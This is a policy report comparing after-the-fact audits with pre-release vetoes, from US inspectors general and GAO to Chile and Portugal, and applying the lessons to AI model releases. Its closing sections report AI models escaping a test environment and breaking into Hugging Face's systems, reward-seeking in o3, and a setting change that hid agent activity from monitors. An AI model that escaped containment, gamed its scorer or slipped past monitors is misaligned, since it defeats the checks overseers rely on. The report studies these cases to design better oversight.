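# Retrospective audit and pre-release veto in the oversight of AI models

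## What government watchdogs do, and what an AI release is

Overseeing AI releases means checking whether a new AI model is safe enough for people outside the company that built it to use. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated assistant. The overseer is any person or body that does this checking, either inside the company (such as a safety team or board committee) or outside it (such as a government agency). An overseer can examine a model after its release, publish the findings and recommend changes, or examine it before release with the power to block it. The question is which of these roles an overseer should have.

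Governments have long experience of reporting on actions after they happen. In the United States, much of that work falls to inspectors general, officials inside federal departments who examine how those departments spend money and run their programs. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998) traces the offices to a run of management scandals in the 1970s, which led Congress to pass the Inspector General Act of 1978. According to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the inspectors general's own council, more than 70 Offices of Inspector General (OIGs) employed about 13,800 people and issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

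### The steps of an audit

An audit is an independent examination that produces findings about past conduct or an existing system. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General describes it as a look at "the past performance of an entity, program or function", with the aim of improving future performance. The steps vary little between offices.

An audit starts with the choice of a subject. The Labor Department's inspector general draws up an annual plan, weighing programs by their dollar value, their exposure to fraud and waste, and how much attention auditors have already given them. Senior managers and members of Congress can suggest topics. Auditors at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also follow up complaints to their hotline and carry out some audits because the law requires them, according to HUD OIG's *The Audit Process*. The Defense Department's inspector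 general leaves room for audits outside the planned cycle.

HUD's auditors then do a survey, a first round of fieldwork in which they learn how the program runs and try out their planned tests. If they find too little cause for concern, no audit follows. Otherwise they go on to the main fieldwork, in which they conduct interviews, examine records and data, and test whether the program's controls work. At the start they hold an entrance conference, where they tell the managers what they plan to examine and how long they expect it to take.

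To turn this material into a finding, auditors compare what is happening with a criterion, describe the gap and look for its cause. This is the method in the *Office of Audits Assignment Process* of FDIC OIG, the watchdog for the agency that insures bank deposits. It depends on a rule or standard set beforehand, so auditors can do little with a program that has none.

Managers usually learn an audit's findings before the report is published. The Labor Department's auditors share findings as they emerge, partly so that managers can correct misunderstandings and partly so that they can start fixing problems at once. After the fieldwork, auditors write a draft, which the Labor Department's auditors do not make public, and hold an exit conference to discuss the results. HUD's auditors ask for written comments within 10 to 15 days and print them in the final report with their own evaluation. They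 send the report to the department and to members of Congress, and post it online within three days.

The final report makes recommendations, each a finding with a proposed action that the audited body may accept or reject. Follow-up then takes much of the time. HUD and its inspector general have 180 days by law to agree on what the department will do about each recommendation, though HUD aims for 120. HUD then aims to finish the fixes within a year of that agreement, or longer if a year is not feasible. If an audit took a year and follow-up used the full 180 days and the full year, the last fix would come two and a half years after the audit began. The Labor Department's auditors call a recommendation "resolved" when the two sides agree on a remedy and "closed" only when the agency has carried it out.

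### How long audits take, and how much advice stays open

A year is optimistic for the first part. The Labor Department's auditors aim to complete 80 percent of their audits within twelve months of the entrance conference, but in fiscal year 2025 they completed 55 percent in that time, according to the Department of Labor OIG's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report and FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*. In its proposed remedy, the office refers to finishing *draft* reports within twelve months, so final reports may take longer.

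Homeland Security's inspector general has done worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of Congress, reported in *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) that eight of the 102 audits the inspector general's office completed in fiscal year 2017 had taken more than 18 months, compared with 35 of the 67 it completed in 2020. The number finished within a year fell from 79 to seven. Chris Currie, who directed GAO's review, told Congress that late reports sometimes "lack the most current information" about the agency's policies, according to Federal News Network. The figures come from a bad period at an office with high turnover among its leaders. The office has since set target times and built a dashboard to track them, and GAO has closed its recommendations on timeliness as implemented.

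Other offices keep to their timetables. The auditors at the Department of Education completed 92 percent of their audits, inspections and short "flash" reviews by the agreed dates, against a target of 75 percent, according to the Department of Education OIG's *Performance Results Report for FY 2025* (2026). Agreed dates can be far off, so this figure measures punctuality and is a poor guide to speed.

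Audits of AI have generally been no quicker. GAO's audit of how the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, uses AI ran from April 2024 to March 2026, according to FedScoop. Even a short report can be out of date when it is published. The Department of the Interior OIG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025), a flash report, described the department's AI tools and policies as of October 2024, but an executive order of January 20, 2025 made part of it out of date before it came out.

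Nearly 12,800 recommendations from federal inspectors general are now open. About 6,000 of them are between one and five years old, and some 2,000 are older. Some remain open because the fixes need new computer systems or a change in the law, rather than because of neglect. An agency may also have accepted a recommendation that is still open. The Education Department accepted every recommendation that it and its inspector general resolved in fiscal year 2025. But completing a fix is much harder than agreeing to it, and recovering money can take even longer. In 2009 the department's inspector general found that the student lender Sallie Mae had received about $22.3 million in federal overpayments. In fiscal year 2025, some sixteen years after the audit, Navient, the company that Sallie Mae later became, agreed to pay $15 million to settle the matter.

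The offices are also shrinking. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by Jaron León and Chris Piper of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, reports that inspectors general's offices in the Cabinet departments had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. On average, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in 2020 to 2024. The count does not measure how ambitious each report was, but León and Piper see little reason to think the offices have switched to fewer, more thorough reports.

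### Two faster warnings

Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in a program must report them to the head of the agency immediately, without waiting for the final report. The head then has seven calendar days to send that report to the responsible committees of Congress, with any comments. Kaiser and Duffy add that the head must pass it on unaltered. People in the field call this report the seven-day letter.

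The agency head must tell Congress about the problem within seven days but need not fix it by then, and the program may continue in the meantime. The procedure makes it hard for an agency head to withhold bad news.

The other instrument is the management alert, a short public document on one urgent matter, which some offices call an alert memorandum or an advisory memorandum. In November 2024 the Department of Labor OIG used one to report that the federal agency that inspects mines had never carried out its mandatory inspections in at least three Pacific territories, American Samoa, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The agency knew that miners were working there and had known of hazards at the mines since at least 2016. Congress and the public did not have to wait for a full audit, but the alert still came about eight years after the agency knew of the hazards.

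A more recent alert concerned AI chat tools used by clinicians in Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. The VA's inspector general was reviewing the tools and found that the hospital system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve their risks. FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* describes how the inspector general published a memorandum on this "potential patient safety risk" before the review was finished, so that the hospital system's leaders would know of it. The review was fast by the standards above, running from October 2025 to February 2026, according to FedScoop. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, made three recommendations. Clinicians were using the tools throughout the review, and the inspector general had no authority to switch the tools off.

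### Why an audit ends in advice

Inspectors general can demand any record their department holds and issue subpoenas for documents, and the head of the department may not stop an audit except in a few national security and criminal matters. But inspectors general cannot run the department. Section 9(a)(2) of the 1978 Act allows the head of a department to move related offices and duties into the inspector general's office, but not "program operating responsibilities".

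The Labor Department tested the meaning of that phrase in the late 1980s. Its inspector general claimed the authority to investigate private employers under the wage and workplace safety laws the department enforces. The department's chief lawyer disagreed and asked the Justice Department for an opinion. The Justice Department's *Inspector General Authority to Conduct Regulatory Investigations* (1989) concluded that an inspector general may investigate how the department conducts such investigations but may not carry them out, and that the head of the department cannot assign the inspector general that task.

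Their reasons go back to 1978, when Congress found that audit units reported to the officials whose programs they audited. Congress wanted an objective official with no policy duties that, in the words of a Senate committee, "could divert his attention or divide his time". By the same reasoning, an inspector general at an agency that licensed AI models could examine how the agency had handled a license, but could not grant or refuse one.

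Under the U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities*, inspectors general must follow the audit standards of the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. Those standards also forbid auditors to make management's decisions for a body they audit, because the auditors could end up reviewing their own decisions. For example, an auditor who approved a contract in March and audited it in September would have an interest in finding that the approval was sound.

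When the Labor Department's inspector general and an audited agency cannot settle a dispute, the department's Audit Followup Official decides what to do. The U.S. Code calls the agency's response to an audit a "management decision", and if management decides that no action is necessary, that decision also counts as the "final action" on the audit. An agency can therefore complete the procedure without changing anything. It cannot easily keep this quiet, however, because inspectors general report to Congress twice a year and describe the recommendations that agencies have not carried out.

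These arrangements are choices of law and professional custom. Section 9(a)(2) limits what a department head may transfer, but Congress could pass a different statute giving an overseer a veto, and public auditors in some countries approve certain decisions in advance. Anyone who designs an overseer with a veto would still have to address the worry about self-review.

### From training to general access

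Advice after the fact suits a program that runs for years, because what auditors learn in the third year can improve the fourth. By contrast, AI companies now replace their leading models within months of release.

A company trains an AI model by running huge quantities of text, images and computer code through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights until the network predicts that material well. Further training shapes the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and carry out longer tasks. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Companies save many versions during training and may continue training after the first tests, so the version the public gets is not always the one that testers examined.

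The company's own staff are usually the first to use the model, for example to write code or run experiments. The model can already cause harm at this stage if it misuses its access to the company's systems or if someone steals its weights. The power to stop a release would not prevent either of these.

Testing overlaps with both training and internal use. Testers measure what the model can do, such as whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen or break into a computer network. They also study how it behaves, including whether it deceives its users, and try to get around its safeguards. Some companies let outside evaluators take part. Test results alone seldom settle whether a model should be released, so somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. An overseer with the power to refuse a release would share in that judgment or take it over.

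The company may next give access to selected partners, such as security firms or a few large customers, and later to everyone. In this report, a release happens when users outside the company can first use the model, whether they are a few partners or the general public. If a rule applied only to general access, a company could give hundreds of businesses access to a model without triggering it.

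General access comes in two forms. A served model runs on computers that the company controls or rents, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can change its safeguards, limit who uses it or cut off access. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the model's files, and anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines, so nobody can recall the copies once they have spread.

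### Hold, veto and withdrawal

An overseer of releases might have three powers that an inspector general lacks. A *hold* is the power to delay a release for a limited time, after which the company may go ahead even if the overseer still objects. A *veto* is the power to refuse a release until the company satisfies the overseer or a higher authority overrules the refusal, which puts the burden on whoever wants to proceed. *Withdrawal* is the power to take a released model, or access to it, away from users. It works on served models, but with an open-weight model the company can do little more than delete its own copy from the web.

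An overseer that can hold or veto a release can make two kinds of mistake. A *mistaken release* lets out a model that should have been stopped. For example, testers might fail to notice that a model will guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers, and after the release a hospital loses its patient records in such an attack. A *mistaken refusal* is a veto or hold that stops or delays a model that was safe enough to release. For example, a test might wrongly mark a model as dangerous, and the overseer might hold it for three months while the company finds the fault in the test. In those months, the hospital's security staff could have used the model to find the weak point in their network before an attacker did.

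## Public auditors who approve decisions in advance

In Chile and Portugal, certain government decrees and contracts cannot take effect until the state auditor has checked that they are lawful. American inspectors general lack this power. The United States once required a similar check on payments, and a losing bidder can still suspend a government contract by filing a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These arrangements provide several decades of evidence on how a veto, or a shorter hold, burdens the office that operates it.

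State auditors set out the trade-off in 1977, at a congress in Lima of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), whose members are national audit offices. The text they adopted, now published as *The Lima Declaration* (2019), distinguishes pre-audit, a review before the fact, from post-audit, a review after it. According to the text, pre-audit by a national audit office can prevent damage, but it creates "an excessive amount of work" and blurs responsibility. Post-audit shows who was accountable, may lead to compensation and may keep a breach from recurring. *The Lima Declaration* lets each country decide whether its audit office should do pre-audit, but calls post-audit indispensable for every audit office.

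The delegates also called effective pre-audit, or checking decisions in advance, indispensable to governments, but added that a body other than the audit office might carry it out. They left open whether an office that must audit afterward should also approve decisions beforehand.

The less obvious of the two drawbacks is blurred responsibility. Suppose a ministry signs a ruinous contract that the auditor has approved. The minister can point to the approval, and the auditor can reply that the check covered only the contract's legality. Section 9 of the declaration is meant to prevent this by making the government "fully and solely responsible" for what it does, whatever the auditors found, except when they deliver their findings as enforceable judgments. The rule therefore helps least when the auditor's decision is binding, because a binding approval or refusal comes close to being such a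 judgment.

### Checking every voucher in Washington

Congress created GAO in 1921 as the General Accounting Office and gave it the power to disallow a payment and make the officials responsible repay the money. Its auditors worked from vouchers, the documents that support a claim for payment. GAO has since described its work up to the end of the Second World War as a "highly formal, legalistic review of each voucher".

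At first the auditors usually saw a voucher after the government had paid. In March 1927, under the first Comptroller General, John Raymond McCarl, the audit division began to check some vouchers before payment. *GAO History 1921-1991* (Trask, 1991) recounts McCarl's argument that checking first let the government keep its money while the auditors worked. After payment, it had to recover the money from the recipient, which took time and money and did not always succeed. In 1930 the division checked 721,561 vouchers in advance and found 97 percent of them correct, leaving more than 21,000 with errors. Whether those errors justified checking the rest depends on how much money they involved, which the count does not measure.

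McCarl used his powers on both small and large matters. He stopped General Douglas MacArthur, the Army chief of staff, from buying Purple Heart medals with surplus clothing funds. In 1934 he ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt's plan to spend $15 million of drought relief money on a belt of trees across the Great Plains. Presidents and departments resented this, and several tried to strip GAO of its functions. Roosevelt's Committee on Administrative Management also objected on principle that the Comptroller General prescribed the accounting systems that agencies used and then audited the results, which left him "in the anomalous position of auditing his own accounting". Congress passed none of the bills to move those functions elsewhere.

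The volume of payments did more to change the system than the president's objections did. GAO had about 1,950 employees in 1933 and just under 5,000 by the middle of 1938, as Roosevelt's New Deal programs multiplied the payments. During the war, the number of vouchers it received rose from 26 million in 1943 to 61 million in 1944. GAO lengthened its workweek from 39 hours to 48, but an estimated 35 million vouchers were still waiting when the war ended. Its staff peaked at 14,904 in the spring of 1946. At least some of this checking followed payment, so these figures reflect the labor of examining every item, not just the labor a veto requires. If every payment had needed approval first, the backlog would have left suppliers unpaid during the war.

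The backlog also hurt the quality of the work. After the war, GAO rushed through its overdue audits of transportation payments and then dismissed many of the freight examiners it had hired to do them. Some of those examiners told Congress that colleagues had stamped many vouchers as audited without examining them. After hearings in the House, Comptroller General Lindsay Warren set up a separate division in 1948 and had the payments audited again. GAO found millions of dollars in overcharges, mainly by railroads. An overseer with a veto over AI releases could fail in the same way, and its stamp would do more harm because people would take it as proof that someone had examined the model.

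By then GAO had a better model in the division Warren had created in 1945 to audit government corporations, staffed with accountants from private practice. Its auditors examined questionable items, sampled the others, and reviewed whether the corporation's own controls worked. Warren extended this approach to ordinary agencies in October 1949. The Budget and Accounting Procedures Act of 1950 then required the Comptroller General to consider an agency's internal controls when deciding how many vouchers to check. The act also made agencies responsible for their own accounting systems, under standards that GAO set. GAO had largely stopped approving payments in advance and had begun to examine whether each agency's own controls worked.

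### Chile's comptroller and the president's insistence

Chile has kept advance approval. Its comptroller general, whose office is independent of the ministries, reviews government decrees and resolutions in a procedure called *toma de razón*, roughly "taking note". The power comes from Articles 98 and 99 of the Constitution (Contraloría General de la República, 2024). The comptroller takes note of a lawful act, which then goes forward, and returns an unlawful one with an explanation of what is illegal. Law 10.336, which governs the office, allows fifteen days for this, and the comptroller can add fifteen more for serious reasons.

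The president can overrule the comptroller by insisting on the decree with the signatures of all the ministers. The comptroller must then let the decree through and send a copy to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. This arrangement is nearly as old as the office, which dates from 1927. Diario Constitucional (2021) quotes an early decree that required every minister to sign.

Each part of this procedure makes it politically harder to insist. A single minister who refuses to sign can stop it, so the president has to persuade the whole cabinet that the decree is worth it. Ministers who sign put their names to an act that the comptroller has called illegal, and the copy goes to a chamber that can impeach them. The president therefore insists only when the decree matters enough, while the comptroller can object on legal grounds without fear of paralyzing the government.

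Chile's president can override the comptroller's ordinary legal objections, but not the most serious ones. If the comptroller objects that a decree violates the Constitution, the president has ten days to take the dispute to the Constitutional Court, which decides it. The president also cannot release spending above the constitutional limit, however many signatures the decree carries.

The comptroller has also kept the workload down by exempting whole classes of acts from advance review, under the rules in Contraloría General de la República's *Fija normas sobre exención del trámite de toma de razón* (2019).

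### Portugal and Italy narrow their controls

Portugal's audit office, the Tribunal de Contas, is also a court. Tribunal de Contas (2025) describes it, following the Constitution, as the supreme body for reviewing the legality of public spending. Larger public contracts need its prior approval, the *visto prévio*. The judges check whether a contract is lawful and whether the budget covers it, but leave it to the officials who signed it to judge whether it is wise. They have 30 days, though this period is paused while they wait for missing information. If they have not refused by the deadline, the contract counts as approved.

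Under such a rule, called *deemed clearance*, a decision may go ahead if the overseer has not objected in time. This protects the people waiting for an answer from a slow overseer, but everyone else then bears the risk that the overseer is overloaded. If GAO had worked under this rule in 1945, each of its 35 million waiting vouchers would have gone through once its deadline passed.

The court examined 1,848 cases in 2025 worth €13.6 billion in total, up 18 percent in value from the year before, according to Jornal Económico's *Valor controlado na fiscalização prévia sobe 18% num total de 13.600 milhões* (2026). The average was about €7.4 million, but most cases were probably smaller, since a few very large contracts pull an average up.

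The figure matters because the government set out in 2026 to exempt contracts of up to €10 million from prior approval. RTP's *Ministro da Economia não antevê problemas com fim do visto prévio* (2026) reports that the economy minister saw no danger in this, arguing that projects paid for by the European recovery plan already went ahead without such approval and that there had been no news of problems. This is weak evidence, since an office that checks fewer contracts will find fewer problems.

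Filipa Urbano Calvão, the court's president, told a parliamentary committee in September that the reform risked making public managers less accountable. The government replied that it wanted less bureaucracy and delay (Ralha, *Audição reforça discórdia entre Governo e Tribunal de Contas*, 2026). By October, Calvão saw grounds for sending the reform to the Constitutional Court (Observador, *Presidente do Tribunal de Contas ameaça recorrer ao Constitucional para travar Governo*, 2026). Parliament passed the law on October 21 with the votes of three parties of the center and right (Executive Digest, *Deputados aprovam nova lei de organização e processo do Tribunal de Contas*, 2026).

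Under the law, public bodies could also skip prior approval for contracts above the €10 million threshold if they have internal controls that include periodic audits, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Deputados aprovam nova lei de organização e processo do Tribunal de Contas* (2026). The US Congress made much the same arrangement with American agencies in 1950.

Calvão's warning seems to contradict the Lima delegates, who thought that approval in advance blurred responsibility, but the two views are compatible. Without the veto, a manager can no longer use an approval as a defence, but this makes the manager more answerable only if someone audits the contract later and can impose a penalty. If lawmakers weaken those later checks at the same time, nobody holds the manager to account.

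Until 1994, Italy's audit court, the Corte dei conti, reviewed in advance the legality of nearly everything the ministries decided, down to routine personnel decrees. This slowed the ministries and kept the auditors busy with formal points about small acts, leaving them little time to check whether programs worked. Law 20 of that year limited prior review to a list of mostly major acts and gave the court a broader duty to audit management afterward. It also set a deadline, after which an act takes effect if the court's reviewers have not challenged it. If the court objects, the government can insist, as in Chile. The court then registers the act "with reservation", and Parliament learns of it.

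### A contract suspended by a losing bidder

After 1950, American law went back to stopping decisions in advance in one narrow area. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a company that thinks a federal agency has broken the rules in awarding a contract can file a protest with GAO. If the protest is timely, the agency must delay the award, or suspend work if it has already awarded the contract. To trigger a suspension, GAO must notify the agency within ten days of the award or within five days of a required debriefing, in which the agency explains its choice to the losing bidders. GAO then has 65 to 100 days to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*. GAO has no veto over the contract, and when the suspension ends it can only recommend a remedy.

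The agency can override the suspension. A senior procurement official must find in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not allow the agency to wait or, once the agency has awarded the contract, that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. The official must notify GAO of the finding, and the protester can challenge it in the Court of Federal Claims. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, lists four questions that the court has often asked about claims of urgency:

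- Will serious harm necessarily follow if the suspension stays in place?
- Does the agency have a reasonable alternative?
- How do the costs of going ahead, including the chance that GAO will uphold the protest, compare with the benefits?
- What would the override do to competition and to the integrity of the procurement system?

The law does not require an agency to address these questions. *Fed. Circ. Clarifies Standard For Contesting CICA Overrides* (Arnholt, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court for contract cases clarified the standard for such challenges in June 2026.

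The Reagan administration at first told agencies to ignore the suspension, arguing that GAO, which answers to Congress, could not hold up the executive's contracts. Ameron, a company whose bid the Army Corps of Engineers had rejected, sued. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 1986, in *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*. It did so again on rehearing, after the Supreme Court had ruled in a separate case that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive power. The suspension survived largely because it was short, the agency could override it, and GAO's final decision was only advisory. A permanent GAO veto would have been much harder to defend in court.

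GAO received 1,688 cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and decided every protest within 100 days, according to GAO (2025). Filings have fallen 39 percent since 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. GAO upheld 53 (14 percent) of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, but 52 percent of protesters got some relief because many agencies corrected the problem themselves. The suspension probably encourages this, since an agency waiting for its goods may find it quicker to fix a mistake than to argue.

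Overrides are harder to count because GAO's yearly statistics for Congress leave them out, though Congressional Research Service (2009) compared how often defense and civilian agencies used them. Agencies have used the power often enough for lawyers to complain that it has become routine. An American agency must give a written reason for an override, but the reason goes to GAO and perhaps a judge, whereas a Chilean president's decree goes to the legislature. An agency risks little by using an override that few people see.

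A recent case shows how an agency can resist GAO's advice when a protest does not suspend work on the contract. The Air Force required bidders for portable satellite terminals to offer equipment that was already certified when they submitted their proposals. It then chose iGov Technologies, whose $180 million offer was for a terminal that needed a modification and a new certification. ATP Gov, which had offered a fully certified terminal for $300 million, protested too late to trigger the automatic suspension, so work on the contract went ahead. GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either evaluate the proposals again or rewrite its requirements and start over. More than a month later, the Air Force asked GAO to change the remedy. It did not dispute GAO's findings but argued that ending a contract already under way would cost too much, take too long and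 harm national security.

GAO dismissed the request as late and pointed out that the Air Force had raised the cost itself by letting the work continue. The Air Force still refused, and GAO told Congress that the protester had "no effective relief". Such refusals are rare, and no other agency that year declined to carry out GAO's recommendations in full. But once any decision takes effect, people build on it, and the cost of reversing it grows while the auditor works. A company that releases an AI model and signs up customers could make the Air Force's argument within weeks.

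### Scope, deadlines and overrides for AI releases

The auditors who still hold such powers kept them workable by asking a narrow question about a limited set of decisions. An overseer of AI releases would have far fewer decisions to make than GAO had in 1944, since the leading companies release a handful of important models a year, but its question would be harder to answer. Chile's comptroller compares a decree with a statute and can do so within fifteen days. No statute defines a safe model in such detail, and testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may take weeks and still leave experts divided. Judging whether each model is good for society would overwhelm any overseer. A workable veto would probably have to cover only a short list of severe dangers, with the evidence a company must supply fixed beforehand.

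Bid protests also save GAO work, because losing bidders decide which contracts it examines. AI releases have no good equivalent to these bidders. The people a model might harm do not yet know that they are at risk, and a rival company would know a great deal but have an interest in delay. The overseer would need to choose its own cases or review every release above some capability threshold.

A deadline is easier to copy, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. Under Portugal's rule, a decision is approved by default if the court is too overworked to rule in time. GAO has met its 100-day limit with staff who know the law they apply, but a new AI agency short of experts could not count on doing the same. If a missed deadline led to approval, a company could gain from submitting a model when the agency was busiest, and if it led to refusal, the agency could block a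 release by doing nothing.

The override best addresses the Lima delegates' worry about blurred responsibility. When a president and every minister sign a decree over the comptroller's objection, nobody can later claim that the comptroller approved it. A company could similarly require its chief executive and all its directors to sign any decision to release a model over its safety team's objection, and to send the objection and their reasons to a regulator. Timing would matter more than it does in Chile, where a court can still strike down a decree after it takes effect. The regulator would need the documents before an open-weight model was released, because the weights cannot be recalled once they are online.

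## Audits that take longer than the time between releases

If an audit of an AI model took as long as many federal audits do, the company would probably have replaced the model several times before the report came out. The value of a late report depends on how long the company keeps the old model available, and on whether the auditors studied only that model or the way the company tests and guards all its models.

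### Release dates, 2025 and 2026

The table lists leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest American AI developers. The last column gives the date, if the company has set one, when it stopped or may stop offering the model to software developers.

| Company | Model | Released | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 |
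| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 22, 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | not before February 5, 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | not before April 16, 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | not before May 28, 2027 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | not before June 9, 2027 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | not before September 1, 2027 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | not before November 9, 2027 |
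| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | open to past users only |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | March 9, 2026 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 19, 2026 | |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 |
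| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from its *Model deprecations*, where the company commits to keeping each of its 2026 models available for at least a year. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's release notes for developers. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from endoflife.date, a list that volunteers maintain, and the release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Google Cloud. The shutdown date for GPT-5 comes from *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

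Anthropic released seven successors to Opus 4.1 in 461 days, an average of one every 66 days. The gaps in 2026 ranged from 12 days to 12 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra just under eleven weeks after that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the step to GPT-6 a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also released several models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that are not in the table, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

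Google's release interval depends on which models are counted. Its top models, first the Pro line and then Argon, came out 23 weeks apart on average. But Google described Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, as its most intelligent model for sustained coding and agent work at release, and then released a new Flash model about every five weeks. The interval at Anthropic and OpenAI is roughly ten weeks, which falls between Google's two.

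A table of leading models also omits much of what people use. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Other models reach only a few users. Each Fable release has had a restricted counterpart called Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. An overseer who had to examine all these models would have much less than ten weeks between releases.

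### How much of a model's life a report can reach

Let A be the audit lag (the time from a release to the audit report on it), R the release interval, and S the time the model stays in service, all in weeks. When the report comes out, the company has already released

floor(A/R)

successors, where floor means rounding down. The report can affect at most

max(0, 1 − A/S)

of the model's time in service. The maximum keeps the share at zero when the model has gone before the report arrives.

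Suppose a company releases a model every 10 weeks and keeps each one in service for 26 weeks. If an audit begins at a model's release and takes 52 weeks, the company will have released five successors by the time the audit ends, and the audited model will already be out of service, so the report can't affect its use. If the audit takes six weeks, it ends before the first successor is released, and the report can affect the remaining 20 weeks, or 77 percent, of the model's service.

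Companies differ widely in how long they keep a model available, so the choice of 26 weeks affects the result. The next table applies the same formula to models with known end dates, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model from September 2025.

| Model | Weeks in service | 6-week lag | 13-week lag | 52-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 15.9 | 62% | 18% | 0% |
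| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.1 | 88% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 90% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 91% | 81% | 26% |

A one-year audit can therefore sometimes help a model's users, but for at most about a quarter of even the longest-serving model's life. These percentages are upper limits because they count every week equally, although customers tend to move to newer models, and because they assume that the company fixes the problem on the day it reads the report. If the fix takes F weeks, the lag in the formula becomes A + F. Allowing a year for fixes, as the federal government usually does, would leave no time for users to benefit, though a company can change the safeguards on a served model much faster than a ministry can replace a computer system. The formula is misleading for an open-weight model because S has no end, so the share approaches 100 percent even though the company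 cannot change the copies people already have.

Auditors can also cut the lag by starting earlier. A 13-week audit that begins ten weeks before the release ends three weeks after it. Starting early requires access to unfinished versions of the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that a company can offer such versions through the same kind of interface as a released model, and that testing can run alongside training without holding up the release. The auditors would still have to check that their findings hold for the final version.

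Outside testers have so far worked on this shorter scale of weeks or days. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both visits had a narrow scope, and neither involved testing a model awaiting release. At OpenAI the investigators could not question the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

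### Which findings last

Findings about how a model behaves can go out of date well before its successor appears. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how the model processed images and advised customers who used images to run their evaluations again. OpenAI also lets developers use the name "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently runs on. It introduced the name in May 2026 and switched it to a new version in June, August and October. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that, because of such changes, an accurate audit conclusion may mislead "within days or weeks".

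By the time an audit takes place, the model may no longer be available. Since October 8, Google has sent any request for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an auditor who repeated an old test under the old name would be testing the successor. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, but it has committed to preserving the weights, so it could give an auditor access to an old model if it chose to.

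Findings about a company stay relevant longer than findings about a single model. At Anthropic, METR found that the monitoring system covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitors, and any later model running on the same infrastructure could have exploited this flaw. Faulty tests also carry over, because a company that reused them on its next release would miss the same problems. When Anthropic deliberately built a model that chased high scores by improper means, the company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

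The formula still works for such findings if S is the lifetime of the practice instead of the model. If a company keeps the same release checks for two years, an audit with a one-year lag could affect them for half of that time.

An audit of a retired model can also reveal problems in how the company trains its models. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, became more inclined during training to seek reward from its scorer. METR later identified the urge to understand how the scorer worked as one of the models' main motives in the Hugging Face incident. Even if published a year late, a careful report on o3's behavior would have described a tendency that OpenAI had apparently not removed. Auditors who find bad behavior in a retired model can ask what in the training produced it and whether the company still trains models that way.

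### When inspectors should come unannounced

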